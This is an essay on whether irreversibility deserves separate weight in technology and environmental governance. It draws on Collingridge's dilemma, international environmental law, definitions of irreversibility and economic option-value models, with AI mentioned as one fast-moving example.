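# Irreversibility as a Criterion for Governing Fast-Moving Technologies

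## Why reversibility is proposed as a separate test for new technologies

Governments and companies deciding how to handle a new technology usually ask how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. They can also ask whether anyone could undo the harm. As a working definition, an outcome is irreversible when a given actor cannot undo it within a given time at a cost worth paying. Diplomats have used the word in environmental agreements since 1972, and the same question now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), which companies are building into ordinary life faster than legislatures can write rules for it.

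Two risks can have the same probability and first-year damage but differ in whether their cause can be removed. For example, a bank regulator might face a 1% chance that new payment software will fail and cost customers $1 billion in its first year, while a water authority faces a 1% chance that a new industrial compound will leak into an aquifer and do $1 billion of damage in its first year. Engineers can withdraw the software to stop the losses, but nobody knows how to remove the compound from the aquifer. Proposals for a separate reversibility test address whether policy should treat such risks differently.

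Most people would say yes, and standard policy analysis gives the same answer, because the aquifer goes on costing money. Analysts compare risks by *expected value*. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, so each of these risks carries an expected loss of $10 million in its first year. For later years they apply *discounting*, which shrinks a future cost by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. At 3 per cent, a loss of $1 billion a century from now counts as about $52 million today; at 7 per cent, it counts as little more than $1 million. If the polluted aquifer costs $1 billion every year for ever, the total loss in today's terms is about $33 billion at the lower rate and $14 billion at the higher one. Multiplied by the one in a hundred probability, the expected loss is $333 million or $143 million, against roughly $10 million for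 the software. Permanence raises the expected loss by making the damage larger, without any special rule about irreversibility.

The comparison is harder when the totals match. Suppose the software failure costs $33 billion once, so that at 3 per cent both risks carry about the same expected loss. Regulators may still have a reason to guard harder against damage to the aquifer, because estimates change. If people discover in thirty years that they need that water far more than anyone guessed, they can do nothing about it, whereas a regulator who learns something new about payment software can act on it. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open *option value*. Clean groundwater may also have no real substitute, whatever price an analyst puts on it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, separates these two ideas and warns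 that "irreversible" is poorly defined without them, since any use of time, even an afternoon of tennis, is irreversible in a literal sense.

The thesis examined here has two parts. The first is that governments and companies should give irreversibility weight of its own, beyond what it adds to the size of the damage, when they choose what to govern early. The second is that policy currently gives it too little. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, believing that regulators already worry enough about permanence. Sunstein defends a version of the first, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, whose general attitude is "act, then learn" rather than the more tempting "wait and learn." *Irreversible Social Change* (Pols and Romijn, 2013) supports the second, at least for social changes such as the breakdown of local institutions, which it argues policy makers systematically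 undervalue.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The calculations above depend on the one-in-a-hundred figure, but for a new technology there is often no such figure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the usual terms. Under *risk*, in the technical sense, a decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and can give each a probability. Under *uncertainty*, the outcomes are known but the probabilities are missing or too vague to use. Under *ignorance*, some of the possible outcomes are unknown too.

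Expected value works only for risk, and the rules proposed for uncertainty can conflict. In a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, retold in the encyclopedia, a lake seems to be dying. Some scientists think adding iron acetate would save it, others think it will recover anyway, and others think it will die regardless. The iron would also do some harm to animals that drink the water. Suppose the death of the lake scores −12 and the harm to the animals −5. Maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst case, favours leaving the lake alone, because adding iron could end at −17 and doing nothing can end no lower than −12. Minimising the largest possible regret, meaning the gap between the actual outcome and the best one available, favours adding the iron, because that regret is 5 with iron and 7 without it. Neither rule takes account of whether someone could bring the lake back,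 unless an analyst has already included that in the −12.

Reversibility is proposed as a separate test because people might be able to judge how hard it would be to reverse a decision that turned out badly, even when nobody can estimate how probable a harm is.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British researcher on science and technology policy, argued that avoiding a technology's bad effects depends on two conditions that rarely hold at the same time. Somebody must know that the effects exist or are coming, and somebody must be able to change the technology. Early on, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling the technology, according to a passage from the book quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Once the consequences are plain, "control has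 become costly and slow".

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but no one could have foreseen smog or the problem of lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the damage, but the car is very hard to change because so much else depends on it. Collingridge used the term *entrenchment* for the way technologies come to depend on one another, so that altering one means altering many. He also described how planners can entrench a technology by being careful. Electricity planners, afraid of shortages, forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and demand rises, which makes the forecast look sound.

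Collingridge thought that trying to predict better was hopeless, since people decide about new technologies under ignorance. He proposed choosing decisions that are easy to correct, a property he called corrigibility. A decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the damage it does is small and they can end it soon and at little expense. In practice, this meant keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and looking for a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Control cost is close to *reversal cost*, the money, time and effort it would take to restore the earlier state or an acceptable equivalent. Where no one can tell the control cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that a wrong choice wastes less.

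Collingridge held that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will behave in the world. His warning signs of inflexibility were long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he applied them to cases as different as high-rise housing and the US space shuttle. An official could check all of these signs before the first accident. If Collingridge was right, officials can use reversibility as a test while it is still too early to use probability or severity.

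Croy objects that correctability costs money, and somebody has to decide how much of it to pay for. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes, because nobody knew that they would need monitoring. Mistakes are certain to happen, but they may not be serious, so a flexible design may be an expensive way to prevent minor problems. When a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS cure, a less flexible route may be the reasonable choice. The objection seriously weakens the strong version of the remedy, that flexibility should guide every choice. It is less of a problem for a weaker version that Croy accepts, which is to make sure that some of the options under development are easy to correct, because ranking two designs by how hard they would be to abandon takes less foresight than working out what the difference is worth.

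Another limit of Collingridge's checklist, more important for the thesis, is that it measures how firmly a society has committed itself to a technology rather than how long the technology's damage lasts. A small, cheap factory with a short lead time passes every item on the list but may still pollute an aquifer with a contaminant that nobody can remove.

Speed makes the dilemma worse because a technology can become entrenched before people detect its harms and respond. Suppose that researchers need ten years to detect a slow-acting harm and legislators need three more to pass a law. A technology that takes thirty years to become entrenched can still be changed easily for another seventeen years, whereas one that takes five has already been entrenched for eight. Writers on technology policy call the lag of law behind innovation the pacing problem, and the Technology Liberation Front's *The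 Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) attributes part of it to users, who adopt new tools quickly and soon expect better ones. The think tank Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* cites cryptocurrencies, which spread within a decade, while collective decisions about them had barely begun. Competition adds to the pressure. Genus and Stirling report Collingridge's view that rivals who all accept one picture of the future compete to get there first and stop looking at alternatives. Fast adoption does help reveal immediate faults, since a million users find them sooner than a thousand do, but it hardly helps with harm that builds up over years.

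One response is *anticipatory governance*, which means preparing rules, monitoring and institutions before anyone knows a technology's effects. Genus and Stirling say that anticipation here means exploring possibilities, not making predictions. This suits a reversibility test fairly well, because a ministry can ask who could stop a system, and how long that would take, without first agreeing on the odds of needing to stop it.

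*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that looks back over some forty years of regulation, finds the dilemma less disabling in practice than Collingridge feared. Industrial democracies have cut many kinds of pollution and made flying extremely safe. Collingridge took civil nuclear power as the clearest case of his dilemma, but the article judges its safety record very good outside Chernobyl. New technologies often do harm through old, well-understood mechanisms such as combustion, which regulators can act on without understanding everything about the technology. Rules usually lag and then catch up. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road, for example, and cleaned them up later.

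But the article counts lagging and catching up as success only if nature does not undergo "sudden collapses or irreversibilities" in the meantime. This condition is probably the best short argument for treating reversibility separately. People ordinarily govern technology by letting it spread and repairing the damage. That method has a decent record, but the record comes from damage that people could repair. The article also lists the kinds of risk that have proved hardest to manage, including those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits AI.

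### How "irreversible" entered policy language

The phrase "serious or irreversible damage", which now dominates international texts, is older than the precautionary principle it is now part of. The 1972 Stockholm Declaration, in the copy held by the UN Environment Programme, calls for a halt to toxic discharges that nature cannot absorb, to prevent "serious or irreversible damage" to ecosystems. That clause does not include the idea of acting before the science is settled, which came from West German environmental policy in the mid-1970s. According to Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the idea reached the international level with the World Charter for Nature.

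The UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) has a separate rule that activities "likely to cause irreversible damage to nature shall be avoided", with no mention of benefits or costs. For activities that merely pose a significant risk, the Charter requires an exhaustive examination and evidence from the proponents that the benefits outweigh the potential damage. It also says that these activities should not go ahead where people do not fully understand their possible effects. No later text of comparable standing comes closer to giving irreversibility separate weight. However, the strict rule covers only damage that is *likely*, so an activity with a small or unknown chance of doing permanent harm falls under the ordinary balancing test.

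Ten years later the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) closed that gap and dropped the prohibition. Under Principle 15, "where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty "shall not" justify postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. A threat is now enough for the principle to apply, but the principle only rules out one excuse for delay and does not require a state to do anything in particular. Article 3(3) of the UN climate convention of the same year (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*) uses nearly the same words, but it replaces "shall not" with "should not" and adds that climate policies should secure global benefits at the lowest possible cost.

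The "or" in Principle 15's phrase "serious or irreversible damage" can be read in three ways. Read literally, it makes irreversibility sufficient by itself, so the principle would apply to a trivial but permanent change, such as the loss of one unremarkable hedge. Hardly anyone wants that. If officials therefore add an unwritten requirement that permanent damage also be serious, "irreversible" becomes redundant, because serious damage was already enough. On the third reading, permanence lowers the threshold for seriousness, so damage that would be too small to count if it were temporary counts when it is lasting. This reading is closest to the thesis, but Principle 15 neither requires nor excludes it.

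Some versions of the precautionary principle dropped the word "irreversible". The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in 1998, covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Sunstein objects that such a strong version forbids everything, including inaction. He later proposed a principle specifically for irreversible harm, partly to narrow the idea while keeping what was sensible in it.

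Two international courts treated irreversible harm differently in 2025. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the ban on conduct that may irreversibly upset the ecosystem on which life depends is a peremptory norm, a rule that no treaty can override. Three judges, including the court's president, dissented. Markus Gehring, who defends the ruling in Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis* (2025), concedes that the court did not follow the standard method for identifying such norms, which looks for acceptance by the international community of states as a whole. The International Court of Justice took a more conventional approach in its climate opinion, holding that the care a state must take rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm. Irreversibility is not part of that scale but appears separately, in the older formula of "serious or irreversible"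 harm. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, explains that a state facing threats of such harm fails in its duty if it disregards plausible signs of risk.

All of these texts are about nature, or about health and nature together. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, notes that irreversibility also matters in medical practice, and Pols and Romijn see no good reason for the Rio Declaration to limit it to environmental degradation, since institutions can be lost as permanently as species. They suggest that risk assessments omit such losses because they are hard to quantify. Much of what people fear from AI is social damage of this kind, such as a dependence on automated systems that no government could end without severe harm, and Principle 15 does not cover it.

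## What makes an outcome irreversible

Time runs one way, so in the strictest sense nobody can undo anything. Sunstein gives the trivial example of an afternoon of tennis, as well as examples from government. If officials delay an oil project in Alaska by five years, nobody gets that oil in the years when it would otherwise have come to market. If a state builds a highway in May, nothing else can happen on that land in May, even if a later government removes the road. Every act is therefore irreversible if one describes it narrowly enough. But it is just as easy to conclude that no act is irreversible. *Evaluating irreversible social harms* (Pols and Romijn, 2017) points out that people could in principle undo the effects of any change, given enough time, energy and money.

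They define "irreversible" relative to a particular party, so a change is always irreversible for someone. New soil will form on a geological timescale, but a farming community with eroding soil needs to know whether its own members can restore the land on a human one. The working definition is relative in the same way, and its limiting case is an outcome that nobody can ever undo. Anyone applying the definition has to name the actor, the time and the cost, and say what would count as undoing the outcome.

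### What environmental scientists mean by the word

Scientists often use "irreversible" without defining it. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) screened the full text of 996 articles for *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* and found 91 in which irreversibility or reversibility was important to the argument or the results. Of those 91, 74.7 per cent gave no definition. Some of these omissions are harmless, since specialists may share an unwritten understanding of the term. But 27.5 per cent of the literature also warned against an outcome or signalled urgency, and a reader from another field may not know what the warning means. The review covered only natural science, left out research on combined social and ecological systems, and did not search for synonyms such as "irretrievable", so it is weak evidence about how lawyers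 or economists use the word.

The articles used "irreversible" in two senses. In the categorical sense, a change can never be undone, as with extinction. In the relative sense, a change cannot be undone on a timescale that matters to people, but may be reversible over a longer one. "The loss of this ice is irreversible" could therefore mean that the ice will never return or that it will be gone for a thousand years.

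Even careful definitions of the relative sense differ. Buhr and colleagues reproduce two from the glossaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate. In the panel's fifth assessment report, a changed state is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took. The sixth report instead compares recovery time with "the time scale of interest". If an ice cap melts in 200 years and would need 2,000 to grow back, the loss is irreversible by the older definition. By the newer one, it is irreversible on a time scale of a century but reversible on a time scale of 10,000 years.

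### Filling in the definition

Whether a change is irreversible can depend on who is expected to reverse it. Pols and Romijn describe a scale with thresholds. Past one, individuals can no longer reverse a change and their community has to step in. Past another, the community lacks the time or resources, though a national government or an international organisation might still be able to reverse it. A village of subsistence farmers may be unable to clean up a poisoned well that the mining company upstream could restore as a routine expense. A company seeking a permit could therefore make damage seem reversible by naming the richest actor able to repair it. It is safer to name whoever would have to do the work and to check that they would have a reason to do it. An actor's capacity can also change. After a lasting financial setback, a community may no longer be able to afford repairs it could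 once have made, so the same damage becomes irreversible for it.

Two influential studies of climate tipping points, both covered in the Buhr review, distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a hundred years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000. Buhr and colleagues think that choosing between such horizons is a matter for democratic debate. A horizon can set both how far ahead to count harm and how long to allow for recovery. If someone who cares about the distant future uses 10,000 years for both, the melted ice cap counts as reversible and seems less worrying. It is better to count harm over the long period and set a much shorter deadline for recovery.

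Cost makes reversibility a matter of degree. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, describes a range that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility at the extreme. He places an action in this range partly by the cost of revoking it, which changes over time. Under the working definition, a cost is "worth paying" when it is lower than the value of what it restores. A scratch on an old car therefore counts as irreversible if removing it would cost $500 but is worth only $50 to the owner. Regulators need another criterion alongside this definition to screen out such trivial damage.

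"Worth paying" also introduces a value judgement. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and considers whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. The working definition is partly evaluative, which is a weakness if officials can declare a loss irreversible simply because they don't want to pay to repair it. They can limit the problem by publishing the estimated reversal cost before their opinion of whether it is worth paying, so that critics can dispute the opinion without disputing the estimate.

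People can also disagree about what counts as undoing. Pols and Romijn give the example of someone who breaks a friend's escargot tongs and buys new ones. The new tongs do the same job, and most people would consider the matter closed. A replanted grove does not settle the matter in the same way for a community that held the old one sacred. Verbruggen calls the two standards functional performance and strict identity, and he defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore a system's functional performance. Pols and Romijn object that a focus on function can miss what a community values for its own sake. They raise this objection to the European Union's No Net Loss initiative, under which a developer may destroy an ecosystem if biodiversity elsewhere makes up the difference.

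A third standard is compensation, usually in money, which can be a fair remedy for an irreversible loss but does not make the loss reversible. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, notes that some losses count as irreparable because no remedy is enough, or because outsiders can never know whether one is.

Bergen (2017) considers a technology reversible if people can halt its further development and use and can also undo its undesirable outcomes. His thesis, *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, draws on the history of nuclear power in India, France and the United States. Collingridge's warning signs of inflexibility mostly concern the first condition. A country that closed all its reactors would still have the waste, which has to be managed for between 5,000 and 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle.

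### Lost flexibility and loss without a substitute

Sunstein's two ideas of irreversible harm, the loss of option value and the loss of something with no real substitute, cover different cases. Economists who think in terms of option value care about lost flexibility, so they treat an investment as irreversible when it is a *sunk cost*, meaning money that nobody can recover. By that standard an advertising campaign is irreversible, unlike a bank deposit, even though nobody considers the campaign irreplaceable.

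A thing can lack a real substitute even when something else would do the same job. Engineers might replace a wild river with an artificial watercourse that carries the same water, but people may have valued the river for its origins and history. Sunstein argues that people do not value a species in the way they value money, so treating its loss as one more cost misdescribes the loss. He does not mean that such things are infinitely valuable, since people will pay only a limited amount to protect a species or visit a beach.

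Lost flexibility and the loss of something unique can occur separately. A company that sinks $2 billion into a factory loses flexibility but destroys nothing unique. If a town demolishes a medieval church when there is nothing left to learn about it, the town loses something unique, but waiting would not have improved the decision. Under the working definition, lost flexibility depends mainly on the actor, the time and the cost, while uniqueness, the absence of a substitute, depends on what would count as restoration. Sunstein thinks flexibility fits climate change best and uniqueness fits extinction, though he admits that uniqueness, unlike flexibility, does not point to any particular policy.

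### Severity, probability, persistence and speed

An outcome can be severe without being irreversible, and irreversible without being severe.

| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | A software fault stops a country's card payments for a week | A large forest disappears, along with its wildlife |
| **Mild** | A badly timed traffic light causes queues | A patient loses a wisdom tooth |

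The forest and the tooth are Sunstein's examples. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but nobody proposes special precautions against it. The payments failure is reversible only for the payments themselves. If a shop goes bankrupt that week, or someone dies because they cannot buy medicine, those further outcomes may well be permanent. Most disasters are mixed in this way, so "irreversible" is more useful for describing particular outcomes than whole events.

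The German Advisory Council on Global Change, which advises the federal government, treated reversibility as a separate criterion for judging risks in its 1998 annual report. *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2006) describes the council's criteria, which include the extent of damage, the probability of occurrence, "persistency" (how long the damage lasts), reversibility (whether anyone can restore the earlier situation, for example by replanting trees or cleaning water) and the delay between a cause and its effects.

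Whether anyone could undo an outcome is a different question from how likely it is to happen, but the two are linked in practice because people can be unsure whether a change is reversible. In an article in the Buhr review, Rosier and colleagues warn that without prior knowledge of a system, researchers generally cannot tell whether it has passed a tipping point, a threshold beyond which change sustains itself, except by removing the pressure and seeing whether the system recovers. One attraction of a reversibility test is that officials could apply it when they have no probabilities to work with, but sometimes they would first have to forecast whether the change could be reversed.

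Irreversibility is easily confused with persistence, which is how long damage lasts if nobody intervenes. Irreversibility depends on whether anyone can intervene successfully. A bad tax can survive for fifty years although parliament could repeal it at any time. Volcanic haze may clear within two years, but a farmer who needs sunlight this summer cannot remove it. Both IPCC definitions of irreversibility count only recovery through natural processes, so they are closer to definitions of persistence. The difference hardly matters for a melted ice sheet, because nobody can rebuild one. It matters a great deal for a river that would stay dirty for a century if left alone but that a city could clean in ten years.

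How fast a change happens is also separate from whether it can be reversed. A payments system can fail in a second and recover by evening, while a glacier may take a century to retreat and much longer to return. Fast changes leave less time to act beforehand, and a long delay between cause and damage can use up that time unnoticed. The IPCC's older definition mixed speed with reversibility by comparing recovery time with the time the change took. By that test, the faster an ice cap melts, the more irreversible its loss is, even if regrowth would take the same time however fast it melted.

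### Five test cases

Extinction is the clearest case, because no one can now bring back a lost species, however much money or time they have. But that judgment depends partly on current technology, and Buhr and colleagues note that proponents of "de-extinction" claim they can overcome even this. If they succeeded, people would still dispute what had been restored. An engineered animal that grazed as the extinct one did might repair the grassland without being the same species.

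Whether a glacier's retreat is irreversible depends on the timescale and on what people need from the glacier. For a mountain village that needs the ice back within fifty years, the loss is irreversible. The ice may return over geological time, but Buhr and colleagues warn that calling the change reversible for this reason treats the species that disappear in the meantime as dispensable. If the villagers mainly need meltwater in summer, an affordable reservoir might replace it, so the loss of water could be reversible even if the loss of the glacier is not.

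Once thousands of people have read a secret, nobody can make it secret again, but its owner may still be able to recover what the secrecy protected. A bank can replace a leaked password in minutes for almost nothing, and the account is then as safe as before. A patient cannot replace a leaked medical history. Both disclosures are permanent, but only the patient's outcome is irreversible in the sense that matters, because the patient cannot recover what the secrecy protected.

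A constitution that legislators can amend but never do is the hardest of the five. Suppose an amendment needs two-thirds of parliament and no proposal has ever reached that number. If most members like the text as it is, the arrangement is reversible, because people who could change it are choosing not to. If a majority has tried repeatedly and the minority that benefits has blocked it each time, the arrangement is irreversible for that majority, even though the constitution allows amendments. The text stays the same in both cases, so an analyst has to find out who tried to change it and what stopped them. The second situation is not always bad. Sunstein observes that societies sometimes give up flexibility on purpose, and gives constitutions as an example. Pols and Romijn note that an irreversible change can be beneficial, as education is.

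A death in an accident meets the definition as fully as an extinction does. If every irreversible outcome called for special treatment, all of road, workplace and medical safety would qualify, and irreversibility would no longer help anyone set priorities. In terms of Sunstein's distinction, the death is a loss with no substitute, because nothing can replace the person who died, but it takes away very little of society's flexibility. The transport ministry can still change the practice that led to the death, for example by lowering the speed limit next month and using the accident record to decide where. When deciding what to govern early, it is usually more useful to ask whether anyone could still correct the practice than whether the outcome is irreversible.

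### Does a full estimate of severity already include irreversibility?

Sunstein raises this objection himself. Permanent harm is worse than temporary harm, so on the ordinary understanding irreversibility is part of what makes a harm serious and works as "a kind of amplifier". A regulator who estimates how bad a harm is and then adds weight because it is permanent has counted the permanence twice. Lists of criteria make this mistake especially easy, because an official who scores extent, persistence and irreversibility separately may be counting one fact three times. *Prometheus unbound* (1999), a report that proposes a list much like the German council's, acknowledges that some criteria are tightly coupled in reality.

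The objection is correct when the estimate is complete. The permanent damage to the aquifer in the earlier example came to about $33 billion at a 3 per cent discount rate. If a city could instead clean the aquifer after three years for $5 billion, having lost $1 billion a year until then, the total loss would be about $8 billion, or slightly less after discounting. The $25 billion difference is the extra loss from being unable to reverse the damage. The $33 billion estimate already includes it, so doubling that estimate because the damage is permanent would be an error.

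A complete estimate must cover the whole period of the damage and specify who could reverse it, when, at what cost and with what chance of success. It must also include a value for being able to act on later information and a defensible way of treating things that have no substitute. Finally, it must account for how one loss can leave people less able to recover from the next, as when a community's financial setback makes other damage irreversible.

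Few severity estimates are that complete. Pols and Romijn suggest that risk assessments tend to omit social losses, and Verbruggen finds that cost–benefit analysis works poorly for highly complex decisions, where some trade-offs are not monetary. Klinke and Renn consider probability multiplied by damage a good measure only for what they call normal risks, which have little uncertainty, low persistence and reversible consequences. An analyst can avoid double counting by stating which of these elements the severity figure includes and giving separate weight only to the rest.

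Irreversibility cannot always be treated as part of a risk's severity, because for some risks nobody can yet estimate severity. The German council used the name Pandora's box for human interventions that cause wide-ranging, persistent and irreversible changes with no clear link to specific damage, at least while the changes are still spreading. People often discover the damage only after the spread is complete. An official may therefore know that nobody could recall a substance long before anyone knows whether it is harmful.

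## Option value: what it is worth to keep a choice open

An official may know that nobody could recall a substance but not whether it is harmful, and may expect researchers to find out within a few years. Economists worked out in 1974 how that prospect should affect the decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects with uncertain environmental costs, using the example of a virgin redwood forest that could be kept for recreation or opened to clear-cut logging. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

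Under four conditions, sparing an ancient forest from logging has a benefit beyond whatever visitors enjoy there this year, because it lets the authorities act on what they learn later. First, the authorities cannot undo a decision to log, but they can still allow logging next year if they spare the forest now. Second, nobody yet knows how much the standing forest is worth. Third, the authorities expect to learn more, perhaps because botanists are still surveying the plants. Fourth, they can delay the decision and the timber will still be for sale when the survey ends. In a passage that Sunstein quotes, Arrow and Fisher conclude that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the ...".

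Analysts often leave out this adjustment by replacing each uncertain future benefit with its average and then choosing as though nobody would learn more later. Henry showed that this shortcut leads to irreversible decisions too often. He used the term *irreversibility effect* for the finding that, under certain conditions, the prospect of learning more makes it best to commit less now to anything irreversible. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that the shortcut may seem irrational and admits that he has used it himself.

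### The two-period model

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the argument in notation Michael Hanemann had introduced a few years earlier. A planner decides how much of a tract of wild land to develop now, d₁, and how much more to develop later, d₂. Each is a share of the tract between 0 and 1, and d₂ cannot be negative because developed land cannot return to wilderness. The planner knows the first-period benefits, B₁(d₁), but the second-period benefits, B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), also depend on θ, which stands for whatever the planner does not yet know, such as whether a plant on the land has medical uses. Both amounts include the value of any land left wild. Benefits are linear in the amount of development, so the best choice in the first period is to develop either all of the land or none.

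Suppose that the planner leaves the land alone now and will learn nothing more. The value over both periods is then

V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

where E means the expected value and max means the larger of the two amounts in braces. The planner averages over everything that θ might be and then picks the better use of the land. A planner who will learn θ before the second period can find out first and pick afterwards:

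V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

*Quasi-option value* is V̂(0) − V∗(0), the value of preserving the land with learning minus the value of preserving it without learning. It can never be negative, because an informed planner can always ignore the information and act as an uninformed planner would. The formal proof uses Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the larger amounts is at least as large as the larger of the averages. If the planner develops everything now, there is no later decision for learning to improve, so V̂(1) equals V∗(1). The prospect of learning can therefore raise the value of preservation but not that of development.

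Two of the assumptions limit how widely this result applies. The first is that the planner must develop all of the land or none of it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions need modifying when the planner can develop part of the land. The second, which Fisher and Hanemann call very important, is that the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. They argue that people discover the uses of a wild plant by studying it, not by clearing its habitat. This assumption is less safe for software, whose faults often appear only in use.

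### A mine that may poison the water

Suppose a regional authority is deciding whether to open a mine that would yield $10 million in each of two periods. There is a 0.3 probability that the mine will poison the water supply in the second period and do $50 million of harm. Geologists will learn between the two periods whether this will happen. Suppose also, for now, that nobody can close the mine once it is open and that there is no discounting.

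| Plan | If harmless (0.7) | If harmful (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the mine now | 20 | −30 | 5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then open it | 10 | −40 | −5 |
| Wait, then open it only if it is harmless | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Never open it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The authority should open the mine on a now-or-never test, because 20 − 15 = 5 is better than nothing. Waiting is better still, because it gives up a certain 10 in the first period but removes any chance of the harm, which makes it worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the geologists were not going to report, an authority that waited would expect to lose 5 by opening the mine in the second period, so it would leave the mine closed and get nothing. V̂(0) is therefore 7, V∗(0) is 0 and the quasi-option value is 7.

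The authority should pay at most 2 for the geologists' work, not 7. Without a report on the way, its best plan is to open the mine now, which is worth 5. With one on the way, its best plan is worth 7. Fisher and Hanemann point out that quasi-option value is a *conditional* value of information, namely what information is worth to someone who has already decided not to develop yet. It is always at least as large as the ordinary value of information, so an official who confuses the two could spend far too much on research.

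The case for waiting also depends on how likely harm is and on how accurate and quick the research is. If the probability of harm were below 25 per cent, opening the mine now would be better than waiting. If it were above 40 per cent, the mine should not be opened now even if the choice were now or never. The option to wait changes the decision only between those figures. If the geologists never raise a false alarm but sometimes miss a real danger, waiting is better only if they would catch the danger more than five times in six. If the second period began ten years after the first and the authority discounted at 3 per cent a year, opening the mine now would be worth about 6.3 and waiting only 5.2.

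### Putting a price on reversal

Now suppose that the authority can close the mine for free before it does any harm. Opening the mine now is then worth 17, because the authority collects 10 in the first period whatever happens and has a 0.7 chance of collecting another 10 in the second, if the geologists find no danger. Opening now beats waiting by 10, although the possible harm is still 50, with a probability of 0.3.

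If closing the mine costs c, the authority has a three in ten chance of paying it, so opening now is worth 17 − 0.3c. Waiting is better once c exceeds about 33. At a closure cost of 10, opening now is worth 14 and the authority should go ahead; at 36, it is worth 6.2 and the authority should wait. Closing a harmful mine saves only 40, the harm of 50 less the 10 the mine would have earned, so the authority would not close it if c were above 40. The value of opening now then stays at 5, as it was when closure was impossible.

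Under the working definition, the harm counts as irreversible only when closing the mine costs more than the 40 it saves. But waiting becomes the better plan once closure costs 34. An authority that sorted projects into "reversible" and "irreversible" would therefore label a mine with a closure cost of 36 reversible and open it too early. Reversal cost is more useful to a regulator than a yes-or-no label, at least when someone can estimate it.

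The same sums can be used to put a price on flexible design. If engineers could build the mine so that closing it later would be free, the authority would get 17, compared with 7 by waiting, so it should be willing to pay up to 10 for that design. This partly answers Croy's objection that somebody has to decide how much correctability to pay for, although that figure depends on knowing what might go wrong.

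### Dixit and Pindyck's version

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for business in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). They started from the financial call option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that could build a factory has a comparable right. When it builds, it uses up that right and can no longer wait for better information, so Dixit and Pindyck count the lost option as part of the cost of building. Here the firm cannot undo its own spending, a sunk cost, whereas in the redwood forest the irreversible damage was to something outside the firm.

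A standard example is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works through the figures at an interest rate of 10 per cent. Building now has a net present value (the discounted benefits minus the discounted costs) of $600, so a firm that had to choose between building now and never building would build. If the firm can wait a year and build only if the price rises, the expected net present value is $773. The option to wait is worth the difference, $173.

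Dixit and Pindyck's option value is thus the value of the best plan when the firm can wait and learn, minus the value of the best plan when it must decide now or never. For the mine that is 7 − 5 = 2, since the best now-or-never choice is to open it at once, which is worth 5. The quasi-option value is 7 because it instead subtracts the value of waiting without information from the value of waiting with it.

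The two values are equivalent only in special cases, not generally as Fisher argued in 1997. Traeger's *What's the Option?* (2013) gives the exact relationship between them and shows how to use each in a decision. If Dixit and Pindyck's value is above zero, the firm should wait. If it is zero, the firm can use the ordinary test of whether the project's net present value is positive. Quasi-option value is harder to use because the firm must also count what it would expect to make if it postponed the project and learned nothing in the meantime, which Traeger calls the simple option value. A project should go ahead at once only if its net present value is greater than the sum of the two option values. For the widget factory, the quasi-option value is $227 and the simple option value of a year's delay is $545. Together they come to $773, which is more than the $600 from building now, so the firm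 should wait. The mine has a simple option value of zero, because an authority that waited without learning anything would never open it, so 7 can be compared directly with 5.

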